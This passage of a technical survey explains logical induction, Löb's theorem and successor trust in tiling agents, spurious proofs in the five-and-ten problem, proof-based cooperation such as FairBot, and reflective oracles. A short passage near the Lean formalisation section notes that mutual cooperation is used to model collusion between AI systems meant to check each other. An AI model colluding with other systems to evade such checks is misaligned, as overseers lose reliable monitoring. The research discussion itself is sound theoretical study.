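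T may neither prove nor disprove a statement, so a share in it may never pay out. We therefore value a trader's holdings on day n in every *plausible world*. A plausible world on day n assigns "true" or "false" to each statement, obeys the truth tables, and makes everything in Dₙ true. A trader *exploits* the agent if the trader's net worth has a lower bound but no upper bound across all days and all worlds plausible on those days. The agent is a *logical inductor* if no efficient trader exploits it.

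For example, suppose the agent prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day and a trader buys one share a day. If the theorem is proved on day 11, the trader has by then spent $5 on ten shares that were worthless in some plausible worlds. From day 11 on, every share is worth $1 in every plausible world, so the trader gains 50 cents a day forever. The trader exploits the agent because its gains grow without limit and it never risked more than $5.

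A trader can also profit from statements that T neither proves nor disproves. Suppose the agent prices the Rosser sentence R at 20 cents and its negation at 30 cents. Ten shares of each cost $5 altogether. In every plausible world, exactly one of R and ¬R is true, so the shares are worth $10 and the trader gains $5. If the agent kept offering these prices, the profit would grow without limit.

Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) list twelve properties of logical inductors in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*. They designed the criterion to ensure only that a program can compute the beliefs and that efficient traders cannot exploit them. The other ten properties follow from these two.

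### How the algorithm sets its prices

The algorithm simulates the traders and chooses prices at which, taken together, they can't make much money:

1. List the efficient traders. We don't have to recognise which programs are efficient. We can pair every program with every polynomial time limit, and treat a program that misses its limit as placing no order.
2. Give each trader a budget. For every trader and every whole number b, run a copy whose orders are scaled down so that it can't lose more than b dollars in any plausible world.
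3. Combine the copies. The copy of trader k with budget b gets weight 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ, and trader k starts only on day k. Large enough budgets have no effect on a given day, so the combined order is a finite calculation. Since the weights shrink so quickly, the combination can never lose more than $2.
4. Find prices for day n at which the combined order gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars in any world.

Step 4 is possible because the orders vary continuously with the prices. One way to adjust the prices is to raise the price of each statement the combination would buy and lower the price of each one it would sell, keeping every price between $0 and $1. Brouwer's fixed point theorem guarantees that this adjustment leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices the combination places no orders, except perhaps to buy at $1 or sell at $0, and neither can make a profit. The algorithm tries sets of fractions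 one after another until it finds prices close enough to these.

Suppose, for example, that only two traders are active and both trade in a single statement A. At price p, trader 1 orders 10(0.6 − p) shares and trader 2 orders 10(0.3 − p), where a negative order is a sale. If no budget limits them, their total weights are 1/2 and 1/4, so the combined order is

5(0.6 − p) + 2.5(0.3 − p) = 3.75 − 7.5p,

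which is zero at p = 0.50. At that price, trader 1's weighted order buys half a share and trader 2's sells half a share. If T later proves A, trader 1 is 25 cents ahead and trader 2 is 25 cents behind. The agent itself loses nothing either way. A trader that is usually wrong eventually exhausts its budgets and stops affecting the prices.

The combination can gain at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = $1 over all days. If some efficient trader exploited the agent, the copy of that trader with a large enough budget would too. The combination would receive a fixed fraction of that copy's unlimited gains, and the other copies could cost it at most $2, so its gains would also be unlimited. This contradicts the $1 limit, so no efficient trader exploits the agent. Oscar Cunningham, commenting on a blog post by Yuan (2016), *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, points out that the combination only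 has to be computable and is not itself an efficient trader.

### Computable prices with an uncomputable limit

A program computes each day's prices, so they cannot be coherent. This algorithm's prices are far from coherent, because on any given day only finitely many statements have a price above $0, which leaves infinitely many theorems priced at $0.

However, the price of each statement converges. Suppose the price of A kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60 cents. A trader could buy a share each time it was low and sell it when it was high. The trader would make at least 20 cents per cycle and never hold more than one share, so it would exploit the agent. (The actual proof uses a continuous version of this strategy.) The argument works for any computable order of theorems, so a speaker who chooses the order cannot keep the prices swinging forever.

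Similar trades show that the limiting prices P∞ are coherent. If T proves A but the price of A converged to 95 cents, a trader could wait until A followed from the released theorems and then buy A every day, gaining about 5 cents each time. If T proves that A and B are not both true, but the limiting price of "A or B" was less than the sum of the limiting prices of A and B, a trader could buy "A or B" and sell A and B. P∞ is therefore a probability distribution over completions of T.

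No program can compute such a distribution, even to within 1/4. It follows that no computable function gives, for every sentence A, a day from which the price of A stays within 1/4 of its limit, P∞(A). If g were such a function, we could compute P∞(A) to within 1/4 by computing the price of A on day g(A).

### Pricing theorems before their proofs arrive

Demski's prior also has computable approximations that are coherent in the limit. Logical inductors differ mainly in how they treat statements whose proofs in T have not yet been found.

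Suppose an efficient program lists theorems A₁, A₂, A₃, … of T. The price of Aₙ on day n then tends to $1, however long the proofs are. If the program instead lists sentences that are refutable in T, the price tends to $0. Garrabrant and colleagues call this *provability induction*.

For example, suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2 but takes a very long time to run, and T cannot prove in general that these are its only outputs. For each n, the statement "on input n, the program outputs 0, 1 or 2" is still a theorem, because T can verify the finished run, and it is quick to write down. So for large enough n, the agent prices the nth statement near $1 by day n, even if the run on input n takes far longer than n days.

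If the price of Aₙ on day n were below 99 cents infinitely often, a trader could buy a share, wait for Aₙ to be proved, and then look for the next bargain. It would make at least a cent each time and never risk more than a dollar, so it would exploit the agent. The length of the proofs doesn't matter, because the trader can wait as long as necessary. But it can't penalise new mistakes while its dollar is tied up, which suggests that the agent might learn slowly. Garrabrant and colleagues chose this trader to make their proof easy, and they note that cleverer traders would act faster.

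"Logical Induction" compares the agent to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who received many formulas without proofs from Srinivasa Ramanujan. After verifying enough of them, Hardy had reason to trust later ones that he could not yet prove.

The agent also learns how statements are related even when it can't tell which are true. In the example, the prices of "the output is 0", "the output is 1" and "the output is 2" add up to nearly $1 by day n. Coherence in the limit alone would not ensure this. If exactly three of every seven statements in some efficient list are true, the prices of each group of seven come to add up to about $3.

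Sometimes there is no pattern to learn. Suppose the nth statement is that a certain digit of pi is a 7, and the digit's position grows so quickly with n that nobody can compute the digit in time. If no efficient method can pick out a subsequence in which 7s are more or less common than one in ten, the price of the nth statement on day n tends to 10 cents. Later, once the process has settled the digit, the price goes to $0 or $1.

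More generally, about 80% of the statements priced near 80 cents are true, provided that this frequency converges. It might not converge if the truth values came in groups of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, with all statements in a group sharing one unpredictable value. The frequency would then swing back and forth forever, and the theorem guarantees only that it repeatedly comes arbitrarily close to the range of the prices.

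### Where the price of an undecidable statement ends up

If T does not refute A, the price of A cannot tend to $0. Otherwise a trader could buy one share when the price fell below 50 cents, another when it fell below 25 cents, another below 12.5 cents, and so on, spending less than $1 in total. Since T never refutes A, there would always be a plausible world in which A was true and every share was worth $1, so the trader's net worth would have no upper bound. Similarly, if T does not prove A, the price of A cannot tend to $1.

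The price of an undecidable statement, such as the Rosser sentence R, therefore converges to a value strictly between $0 and $1. Garrabrant and colleagues also show that this limit is at least C × 2⁻ᵏ away from both $0 and $1, where C is a fixed positive constant and k is roughly the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs the statement.

These results do not determine the limiting price of R, but coherence gives a lower bound. T proves that if T is consistent, then R holds, so the limiting price of R is at least that of Con(T). T also proves that the Gödel sentence G is equivalent to Con(T), so G and Con(T) have the same limiting price.

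P∞ also gives a positive probability to all the axioms in a set being true together, even if the set is infinite, as long as a program can list them and they are consistent with T. One such set comes from starting with T and adding the Rosser sentence of the current theory again and again, forever. An agent that treated each new sentence as an independent coin toss would instead give probability 0 to all of them being true together.

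In the limit, the prices sort every statement correctly, with provable statements at $1, refutable ones at $0 and undecidable ones in between. This alone is a modest result, because a program that answers "undecidable" until it finds a proof or a disproof also settles on the right answer. With either method, the agent can't tell whether the current answer is final.

We can't even set a computable deadline for theorems alone. Suppose f were a computable function such that every theorem A had a price above 1 − ε on all days after f(A, ε). We could then decide whether T proves any given A by running two searches side by side:

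- One looks for a proof of A.
- The other looks for whole numbers b and n such that n is greater than f(A, 1/b) but the price of A on day n is at most 1 − 1/b.

If A is a theorem, only the search for a proof can succeed. If A is not a theorem, its limiting price is below $1, so the other search eventually succeeds. But no program can decide what a consistent T proves, so no such f exists.

### Halting and consistency

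If an efficient program writes out other programs, all of which halt, then the price of "the nth program halts" on day n tends to $1 as n grows, no matter how long the programs run. If instead T proves of each program that it never halts, the price tends to $0. An agent that expected every program to halt would satisfy only the first result.

The results apply only to lists whose members all halt or all provably run forever. We can't know in general whether a list is one of these, so the results do not solve the halting problem.

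The remaining case is a program that runs forever although T cannot prove that it does. The price of "this program halts" then does not tend to $0. But for any computable function f, however fast it grows, the price of "this program halts within f(n) steps" does tend to $0 on day n. T can refute each of these bounded claims with a proof that traces the program's first f(n) steps, and the claims are quick to write down, so provability induction applies. The agent never rules out that the program will halt, but it stops expecting this to happen within any period it can specify.

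If the program searches for a contradiction in T and T is consistent, the price of "no proof of 0 = 1 in T has f(n) or fewer symbols" tends to $1. When T is Peano arithmetic, the price of the full consistency statement, which covers proofs of every length, converges to a value strictly between $0 and $1, because Peano arithmetic neither proves nor refutes that statement.

The two kinds of belief differ most for the theory U, which is consistent but refutes its own consistency. A logical inductor that reasons in U becomes certain in the limit that U is inconsistent. Yet for any computable function f, it is also nearly certain on day n that any proof of a contradiction in U has more than f(n) symbols.

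An agent could become confident in these bounded claims by assuming that every theory is consistent until it sees a contradiction, but a logical inductor can also learn to recognize inconsistent theories. If an efficient program lists theories that are all inconsistent, the price on day n of "the nth theory is inconsistent" tends to $1 as n grows, even if the shortest contradictions are far too long to find by then. If ZFC is consistent, a logical inductor for Peano arithmetic can also become confident that ZFC has no proof of a contradiction up to any given computable length.

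The agent can use its confidence in T to estimate whether a statement is undecidable. T proves that "R is undecidable in T" and "T is consistent" are equivalent, so in the limit the agent gives both claims the same probability. It can therefore be fairly confident that R is undecidable in T, although T never proves it. The probability that G is undecidable in T can't be higher than the probability for R, because G's undecidability also implies Con(T).

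If the agent later accepts Con(T) as an axiom, it can update its existing prices instead of starting again. It replaces its price for each sentence A with its price for "A and Con(T)" divided by its price for Con(T), capped at $1. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the new prices form a logical inductor for T + Con(T). Since this theory proves R, the new price of R tends to $1.

### Statements about the agent's own prices

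T can describe the program that computes the prices. By the diagonal lemma, for each day n there is a statement χₙ for which

T proves: χₙ ↔ Pₙ(χₙ) < 0.8.

So χₙ is true exactly when its own price on day n is below 80 cents. If that price were often well below 80 cents, traders could profit by buying shares in true statements, and if it were often well above, by selling shares in false ones. The price of χₙ on day n therefore tends to 80 cents. The same holds for any threshold p strictly between $0 and $1.

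On day n the agent is wrong about χₙ in one sense, since χₙ is either provable or refutable and its price is near neither $1 nor $0. The diagonal argument against computable coherent probabilities shows that no agent could avoid such a mistake. But T can prove what the price on day n was, and the price of χₙ later moves to $0 or $1. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to someone with a precise brain scanner who asks how likely you think the following claim is, "At 10 o'clock tomorrow, you will give this claim a probability below 80%." As the time approaches, your probability should get so close to 80% that you can't tell which side of it the scanner will report.

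More ordinary claims about the agent's prices cause less trouble. For example, the claim "today's price of Aₙ is between a and b" has a price close to $1 if the price of Aₙ is inside that range by at least a small margin, and close to $0 if it is outside by at least a small margin. Both the margins and the errors shrink to zero over time. There is no guarantee at the edge of the range, where statements like χₙ cause problems.

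As n grows, the agent's price for Aₙ on day n also comes arbitrarily close to the price it expects, on average, to give Aₙ on a chosen later day. So it can't go on pricing statements at 30 cents while expecting to raise them to 60 cents next month.

A stronger result, the *self-trust* theorem, is close to the condition Demski wanted in place of conditioning on proofs. Roughly,

P(A | my later price for A is above p) ≥ p.

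For example, if the agent learned that it would later price A above 95 cents, it would give A a probability of at least about 95% now.

Stated this simply, the rule would fail for some self-referential statements. Suppose A is the statement that A's later price will be below 50 cents. If the later price is 50 cents or more, A is false, so its conditional probability should be 0, but the rule would make it at least 50%. The self-trust theorem avoids this by replacing the sharp condition "above p" with a weight that rises gradually from 0 to 1 as the later price passes p. The agent then trusts its later prices without depending on differences too small for an efficient trader to act on. By Löb's theorem, T cannot prove that every statement with a proof in T holds. The self-trust theorem gives the agent a weaker assurance, which concerns probabilities and holds only approximately.

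### How much the guarantees are worth

Most of these results describe what happens eventually, and the criterion guarantees nothing about the prices on any particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor is still a logical inductor if we change its prices on finitely many days. Their example is an agent that prices everything at $0 on day 23, but the theorem also allows an agent to do so for the first 10¹⁰⁰ days.

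*Logical Induction* (2016) acknowledges that its convergence bounds are poor. Unsolvability is part of the reason, since no method could provide a computable deadline for every theorem. But unsolvability doesn't show that an agent must be slow to learn simple patterns, such as a program always outputting 0, 1 or 2. The paper leaves open how quickly a logical inductor can learn with a given amount of computation.

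The algorithm also requires an enormous amount of computation. To test a possible set of prices, it calculates the traders' combined profit under every assignment of "true" and "false" to the statements they trade. With 100 statements there are 2¹⁰⁰ assignments, or about 10³⁰, and the algorithm may have to test a vast number of price sets.

Garrabrant and colleagues reply that they never intended the algorithm for practical use. They compare it to Ray Solomonoff's method of prediction, which weights every computable hypothesis by its simplicity. No program can run that method, but practical machine learning often uses the same idea of combining many predictors and giving more weight to the accurate ones. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest trying a small set of fast traders in a limited domain, with approximate prices, and say that whether this would work well is an empirical question.

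Another objection is that the agent can't choose what to think about, and we can't tell it to concentrate on Goldbach's conjecture, for example. David Corfield, who has written a book on the philosophy of mathematics, raised this in the comments on Yuan's post. He thought one of the most interesting questions in the field was what gives a mathematician a reasoned degree of belief in a particular conjecture. He quoted John Morgan, who said that experts had no consensus on the Poincaré conjecture until William Thurston made it part of a broader one. Evidence for the broader conjecture then convinced them that both were true, although none of it bore directly on Poincaré's.

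Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a co-author of the 2016 paper, replied that a logical inductor can learn from some analogies. If an efficient program lists pairs of difficult statements from two areas of mathematics, and the statements in each pair are usually both true or both false, the agent learns to give them similar probabilities, except where it has a better way to predict the difference. Mike Shulman, another commenter, doubted that many real analogies take this form. Benson-Tilsen agreed, but argued that if mathematicians have any efficient procedure for making good guesses, some trader uses it, and the agent's probabilities must eventually be at least as accurate.

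That reply is correct but depends heavily on the word "eventually". A trader that imitated a mathematician's judgement would presumably be a long program and appear late in the list. If it were number 1,000,000, it would start only on day 1,000,000, with a total weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. The reply also leaves open how to direct the agent's effort. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest that a separate program could decide which questions to work on, using a partly trained logical inductor to judge which facts are related, but they call this speculative.

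The 2017 paper concedes that the way the agent updates its beliefs is not very transparent. It is also unclear how well the agent reasons about what would follow if a false statement were true. In 1993, a mathematician could sensibly say that if Fermat's last theorem were false, certain unusual elliptic curves would exist. A logical inductor might give similar answers before it sees a proof of the theorem, but nobody has proved that it will. In the limit, the theorem's negation has probability 0, so conditioning on it tells us nothing.

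Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, presents logical induction as a precise way for an agent to assign probabilities to what an unfamiliar program will do, such as whether it will cooperate, before there is a proof. The theorems best support this use when the agent meets a long series of programs that share some pattern. If the agent meets a single program and has to act on day 50, the criterion does not restrict the probability it assigns.

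## Agents that reason about themselves and each other

An agent that has to act soon can't rely on the probabilities a logical inductor would eventually assign to a program's behavior, but it may be able to prove what the program will do. The program could be the agent's successor, an opponent in a game, or the agent itself.

### The Löbian obstacle

Consider an agent that takes an action only if T proves that the action is safe. It is deciding whether to hand over control to a faster successor that follows the same rule and also reasons in T. The agent can't predict the successor's individual choices, so it has to approve them on general grounds:

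1. The successor will take an action only if T proves that the action is safe.
2. Whatever T proves is true.
3. So every action the successor takes will be safe.

The agent can prove the first line by reading the successor's code. The second line requires T to prove □A → A for every A of the form "this action is safe". By Löb's theorem, T proves this implication only when it already proves A. The agent would therefore have to examine the successor's possible actions one by one, which defeats the purpose of delegating.

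Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this problem in 2013. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* calls it the *Löbian obstacle*. It says that an agent "tiles" when it produces successors that share its design and goals. The obstacle applies even to an agent that never builds a successor, because an agent that wants to leave a decision until tomorrow has to trust the proofs it will find tomorrow.

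### What it costs to trust a successor

The simplest response is to give each successor a weaker theory. Let T₁ be T with all the statements □A → A as extra axioms, let T₂ extend T₁ in the same way, and so on. An agent that reasons in T₁₀₀ can approve a successor that reasons in T₉₉, and so on down to T. If T is sound, so are all these theories. But each generation can prove less than the one before, and after a hundred generations the last agent reasons in T and can't approve a successor.

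Another response, called *parametric polymorphism*, lets every generation use the same theory. We add to T a constant κ, which stands for an unspecified natural number, and the following axiom for each statement φ(κ):

if κ > 0 and φ(κ) has a proof in this theory, then φ(κ − 1).

If T is sound, the new theory, T*, is true for every value of κ. The new axioms hold trivially when κ = 0, so everything T* proves is true for κ = 0. The new axioms are therefore true for κ = 1, and by induction for every larger κ. Löb's theorem doesn't interfere, because a proof of φ(κ) guarantees only φ(κ − 1).

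Suppose each agent must prove "there will be no disaster in the next κ steps" before it acts. If its successor will have such a proof one step from now, T* implies that the κ − 1 steps after that will be safe. Together with the present step, that makes the κ safe steps the agent had to prove, so the chain can continue forever.

However, this works only for goals with a suitable countdown. If the goal is that someone eventually presses a button, the agent can't use its successor's proof, because κ might be 0. This restriction avoids the *procrastination paradox*. If the agent could fully trust its successor's proofs, it could argue that it may leave the button alone, because the successor will act only on a proof that someone will eventually press it. Every successor could argue the same way, and nobody would ever press the button.

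A third approach uses probabilities. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* builds on a 2025 theorem by Demski, Hsia and Rapoport about an agent that chooses its responses to all possible observations in advance. Under certain conditions, such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. But the conditions include a coherent prior and logical omniscience, which no program can have. The note replaces omniscience with requirements on a logical inductor and derives the weaker conclusion that the agent's estimated gain from modifying itself, averaged over time, tends to zero. This result needs further assumptions, for example about how the agent's choices in different situations are related.

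### Spurious proofs

An agent can also go wrong by trusting proofs about its own choices. Suppose it can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. Let A be the amount it takes and U the amount it ends up with, so that U = A. The agent goes through proofs in T until it finds one that ranks its options, then takes the better one. One such ranking is

S: (if A = 5 then U = 5) and (if A = 10 then U = 0).

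If the agent finds a proof of S first, it takes $5. That makes S true, because U is then 5 and an "if" statement with a false condition is true in ordinary logic. If it first finds a proof that taking $10 yields $10 and taking $5 yields $5, it takes $10, and that statement is true as well. The order of the proofs therefore determines the action, and the agent can make the worse choice by relying on a true statement. This is the *five-and-ten problem*, and the proof of S is called *spurious*.

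Löb's theorem shows that such proofs can occur. Suppose the agent first searches all proofs of up to k symbols for one that proves S, and considers other rankings only if it finds none.

1. If S has a proof of at most k symbols, the agent takes $5, and S is true.
2. T can verify this from the agent's code, so T proves "if S has a proof of at most k symbols, then S".
3. By a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, S does have such a proof if k is large enough.

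So the agent takes $5. T may be sound, and S is true. The mistake is to read "if A = 10 then U = 0" as a prediction of what the agent would get by taking the $10 bill.

### Doing what one has proved one will not do

A standard remedy is to make the agent contradict any proof that rules out one of its actions. Before comparing payoffs, it searches for proofs of "A is not 5" and "A is not 10". If it finds one, it immediately takes the amount that the proof rules out.

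If T is consistent, this search never succeeds. If the agent found a proof that A is not 10, it would take $10. T could then verify the finished run and prove that A = 10, a contradiction.

The rule prevents short spurious proofs, provided that the first search covers proofs somewhat longer than those in the payoff comparison. T has a short proof that if A = 10 then U = 10, because the payoff is the value of the bill taken. If T also had a short proof that if A = 10 then U = 0, the two together would give a fairly short proof that A is not 10. The agent would have found that proof in its first search, which we have just seen is impossible.

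However, the rule makes the agent harder to trust. T cannot have a short proof that the agent will avoid a particular available action, even a harmful one. A predecessor that wants such a guarantee needs a longer proof or a stronger theory. And if T has a short proof of a contradiction, the first search will find proofs ruling out every action, and the agent will take the first action ruled out.

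### How close this is to Rosser's sentence

We can compare the rule with Rosser's construction by removing the time limit and considering a single action b. Let C be the statement "the agent does b".

Suppose the agent does b if it ever finds a proof of ¬C, and otherwise searches forever. Then T proves that C is equivalent to □¬C, so ¬C is equivalent to its own unprovability and is therefore a Gödel sentence. A consistent theory can refute such a sentence. For example, U proves that the agent will do b, although the agent never does.

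Suppose the agent also looks for proofs of C, and permanently refrains from b if it finds one before a disproof. It then works like the program in Aaronson's proof of Rosser's theorem, which outputs the opposite of the first answer it finds. C holds exactly when a disproof of C comes before any proof of C, so ¬C is essentially a Rosser sentence, and consistency is enough to make it undecidable.

Like Rosser's argument, the practical rule needs only the consistency of T, but it doesn't compare the positions of proofs and disproofs. Consistency is enough because the agent stops searching after a fixed time and T can verify the whole run. The deadline also means that T can eventually prove what the agent does, so C is decidable in T. The rule only rules out proofs short enough for the agent to find before it acts, whereas Rosser's argument rules out proofs of every length.

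### Cooperation through Löb's theorem

The self-confirming reasoning behind spurious proofs can also be useful. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, and if only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other loses 1. Each player gets 1 more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

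Suppose the players are programs that can read each other's code. A program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself would reject an equivalent program with different formatting. Levine describes a better program, FairBot, from work by Mihály Bárász and colleagues. FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof in Peano arithmetic that its opponent will cooperate with it.

Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will. Let A be the statement that both cooperate. If A has a proof, each program will find a proof that the other cooperates, so both will cooperate. Peano arithmetic can verify this, so it proves □A → A. By Löb's theorem it also proves A, and both programs cooperate.

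The original FairBot may search forever. A practical version searches proofs of up to k symbols and defects if it finds nothing. One might expect this to fail, because a proof about a proof about a proof would soon exceed any limit. Critch (2016) shows that it works for large enough k. The theorem concerns a family of statements A(k), one for each k. If T proves, for all large enough k, that

if A(k) has a proof of at most k symbols, then A(k),

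then A(k) does have a proof of at most k symbols once k is large enough. The theorem doesn't provide a practical value of k. Levine lists as an open problem how much longer the proof of A may have to be than the proof of □A → A.

The bounded program can't be exploited if T is consistent and the opponent always stops. If the program found a proof in T that the opponent would cooperate, and the opponent then defected, the defection would also be provable in T, so T would be inconsistent.

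### What the Lean formalisation found

Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, proved the bounded theorem and the cooperation result in Lean. AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the 159,000 lines. Critch had assumed that if a statement has a proof of n symbols, T can verify this with a proof whose length is proportional to n. Duclaux and colleagues proved a weaker bound for a specific theory, a polynomial of degree 16, and showed that it is enough. This step alone took 96,000 lines.

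They also refuted a claim in a 2022 paper by Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell about a program called DIMCID, which defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". DIMCID defects against everyone if its search limit is large enough, although the 2022 paper said that it would cooperate with a program that always cooperates. The reasoning is the same as in the five-and-ten problem. Suppose T has a short proof that DIMCID defects. Then the condition "if I cooperate" is provably false, so DIMCID can prove the whole "if" statement, and it defects. T can prove this implication, and the bounded version of Löb's theorem then gives a short proof that DIMCID defects.

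The result settles one of the 2022 paper's open problems, about DIMCID's match with DupocBot, which is the bounded FairBot under another name. Both defect. Another problem concerned DupocBot's match with CupodBot, which cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent defects. Duclaux and colleagues solved it with a symmetry argument:

1. In their theory, exchanging "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a proof gives another proof of the same length.
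2. The same exchange turns DupocBot into CupodBot, so when these two meet, they must do opposite things.
3. DupocBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.
4. So DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, for every search limit k.

The first step depends on the theory's axioms leaving open which of the two actions has code 0 and which has code 1. In a theory that fixed the codes, the two proofs might differ in length, so the argument wouldn't automatically apply.

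The Lean proofs determine the outcomes of 69 of the 78 pairings among twelve programs. The other nine depend on an open question about how hard it is to prove that a search fails. T can prove that a limited search has failed, but the proof may be too long for the same search to find, as happened with the agent that stopped searching after 10ⁿ steps.

DupocBot faces this problem against an opponent that cooperates only because its own search of up to k symbols fails. DupocBot has to prove that failure in at most k symbols. Duclaux and colleagues show that if DupocBot could do this, their theory would also have a proof, about n symbols long, that the theory has no proof of a contradiction in n symbols or fewer. Nobody knows whether such short proofs exist. Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák showed only that any proof of this statement needs at least nᵋ symbols for some ε > 0.

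Mutual cooperation isn't always good for everyone else. Duclaux and colleagues use it to model collusion between AI systems that are supposed to check each other.

### Probabilities that describe themselves

In 2013 Paul Christiano and colleagues looked for a theory that could describe its own probabilities without contradiction. They added a symbol Prob to the language and required a coherent P with the following property for all rational numbers a and b:

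if a < P(A) < b, then P(a < Prob(⌜A⌝) < b) = 1.

So P is certain of every open interval that contains one of its own values. They proved that such a P exists.

The diagonal lemma gives a statement D equivalent to Prob(⌜D⌝) < 0.8. If P(D) were below 0.8, P would assign probability 1 to Prob(⌜D⌝) < 0.8 and therefore to D, which is a contradiction. If P(D) were above 0.8, P would assign probability 1 to Prob(⌜D⌝) > 0.8 and therefore probability 0 to D, which is also a contradiction. So P(D) = 0.8. P then assigns probability 1 to Prob(⌜D⌝) lying between 0.79 and 0.81, or in any narrower open interval around 0.8. But it doesn't assign probability 1 to Prob(⌜D⌝) being exactly 0.8, since D would then have probability 0. It assigns probability 0.8 to Prob(⌜D⌝) being slightly below 0.8.

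This gives P a kind of self-trust that T lacks. If T is consistent, it can't prove that 0 = 1 has no proof in T. But P(0 = 1) is 0, so P assigns probability 1 to the statement that P(0 = 1) is below one in a million, or below any other positive bound.

But P can't be certain of the general principle. If it were certain that its values are coherent and obey the principle, then by the argument about D it would also be certain that Prob(⌜D⌝) = 0.8. It would then be certain that D is false, which contradicts P(D) = 0.8. No program can compute P, because P is coherent. Logical inductors achieve a similar self-trust with computable prices, but only approximately and over time.

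### Reflective oracles

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, apply the same idea to programs. Their programs can flip coins and consult an oracle, and the oracle answers questions about programs that consult it too. Asked about a program M that always halts with output 0 or 1, and a number p, a *reflective oracle* behaves as follows:

- If M outputs 1 with a probability above p, the oracle answers 1.
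- If the probability is below p, the oracle answers 0.
- If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

Let M be a program that queries the oracle on whether M outputs 1 with probability above 1/2, then outputs the opposite of the answer. If the oracle always answered 1, it would be wrong, because M would always output 0. If it always answered 0, it would also be wrong, because M would always output 1. The answers are consistent only if M outputs 1 exactly half the time, so the oracle must answer 1 half the time. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) works through the same example. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that a single oracle can answer all such questions consistently.

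An agent can use this oracle to choose between two actions, 0 and 1, whose payoffs are scaled to lie between 0 and 1. It considers a program that outputs 1 with probability

(payoff of action 1 − payoff of action 0 + 1) / 2

and asks the oracle whether this is above 1/2. In the five-and-ten problem, let action 1 be taking the $10 bill, and scale the payoffs to 0.10 and 0.05. The probability is 0.525, so the oracle answers 1 and the agent takes $10. No spurious proof arises, because the agent substitutes each action into a model of its environment instead of proving "if" statements about what it will do. But someone has to specify where in the model the agent's action goes.

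The environment may contain other agents that consult the same oracle. In Matching Pennies, one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. Two deterministic programs can't both predict each other correctly, because the one that expected to lose would switch. With a reflective oracle, both play heads half the time. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that such agents always play a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can gain by changing strategy alone. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both therefore defect, even though each can predict the other. FairBot cooperates because its choice depends on a proof about the other player's choice, whereas these agents treat the other's choice as fixed.

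### Reflective oracles and consistent guessers

Later work extends the definition to programs that may run forever. The oracle assigns each program M a value q that is at least the probability that M outputs 1 and at most 1 minus the probability that M outputs 0. The oracle then answers as if M output 1 with probability q.

For a program that uses no coin flips or oracle, this is almost the same as consistent guessing. If the program outputs 0 or 1, q must equal that output. If it runs forever, q can be anything from 0 to 1. Asking the oracle whether q is above 1/2 therefore always gives an acceptable guess, although the oracle may flip a coin for some programs that never halt. So no reflective oracle is computable.

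A guesser gives definite answers, but only about programs that don't consult it. If it also had to predict programs that do, one of them could query it for a prediction of its own output and then output the opposite. A reflective oracle can answer questions about programs that consult it because it may randomise its answers.

According to *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016), some reflective oracle is limit-computable, and no single method solves the halting problem with every reflective oracle. The same is true of guessers. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) extends the limit-computable construction to programs with more than two possible outputs. It builds the oracle through a series of partial oracles, each of which has to meet the requirements for only the first k questions, and a program can check in finite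 time whether it does.

### A predictor among its own hypotheses

Solomonoff's predictor considers hypotheses that programs can compute and gives simpler ones more weight. No program can compute the predictor's forecasts, so the predictor isn't among its own hypotheses. Giving the hypotheses an ordinary oracle doesn't help, because the new predictor's forecasts can't be computed even with that oracle. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) explains that a reflective oracle solves this problem. The hypotheses are then all the probability distributions that programs with the oracle can generate, and one of them is a predictor that does nearly as well as any other. Programs with the oracle can therefore build hypotheses from this predictor's forecasts, and the predictor already takes those hypotheses into account.

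Kusum uses this to show that the predictor can learn a rule that covers only part of its input. Suppose every second bit in a sequence of 0s and 1s repeats the one before it, while the remaining bits follow no computable pattern. Solomonoff's original predictor can fail to learn even this rule, although a rescaled version succeeds. With a reflective oracle, we can construct a hypothesis that predicts each repeated bit with certainty and copies the predictor's own forecasts for the others.

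This hypothesis can outperform the predictor by only a limited number of bits, which depends on the length of the hypothesis's description. The two agree on the patternless bits, so the limit applies entirely to the repeated ones. If the limit is 100 bits, the predictor gives the correct repeated bit a probability below 1/2 fewer than 100 times in the whole infinite sequence, since each such mistake puts it more than one bit further behind the hypothesis. This holds however complicated the patternless bits are, even if an adversary chooses them.

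No program can run this predictor, because it needs a reflective oracle. *Resource-Limited Reflective Oracles* describes a computable version of the oracle that answers questions only about programs that finish within a time limit. The program that queries the oracle about itself and outputs the opposite can finish within that limit, so even this version sometimes has to answer at random.

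## Whether logical uncertainty comes from unsolvability or from limited computation

Unsolvability can't explain every difficulty an agent meets when it reasons about mathematics or about itself, since even a computable reflective oracle sometimes has to answer at random. Writers on logical uncertainty disagree about how much unsolvability explains.

### Uncertainty from a shortage of time

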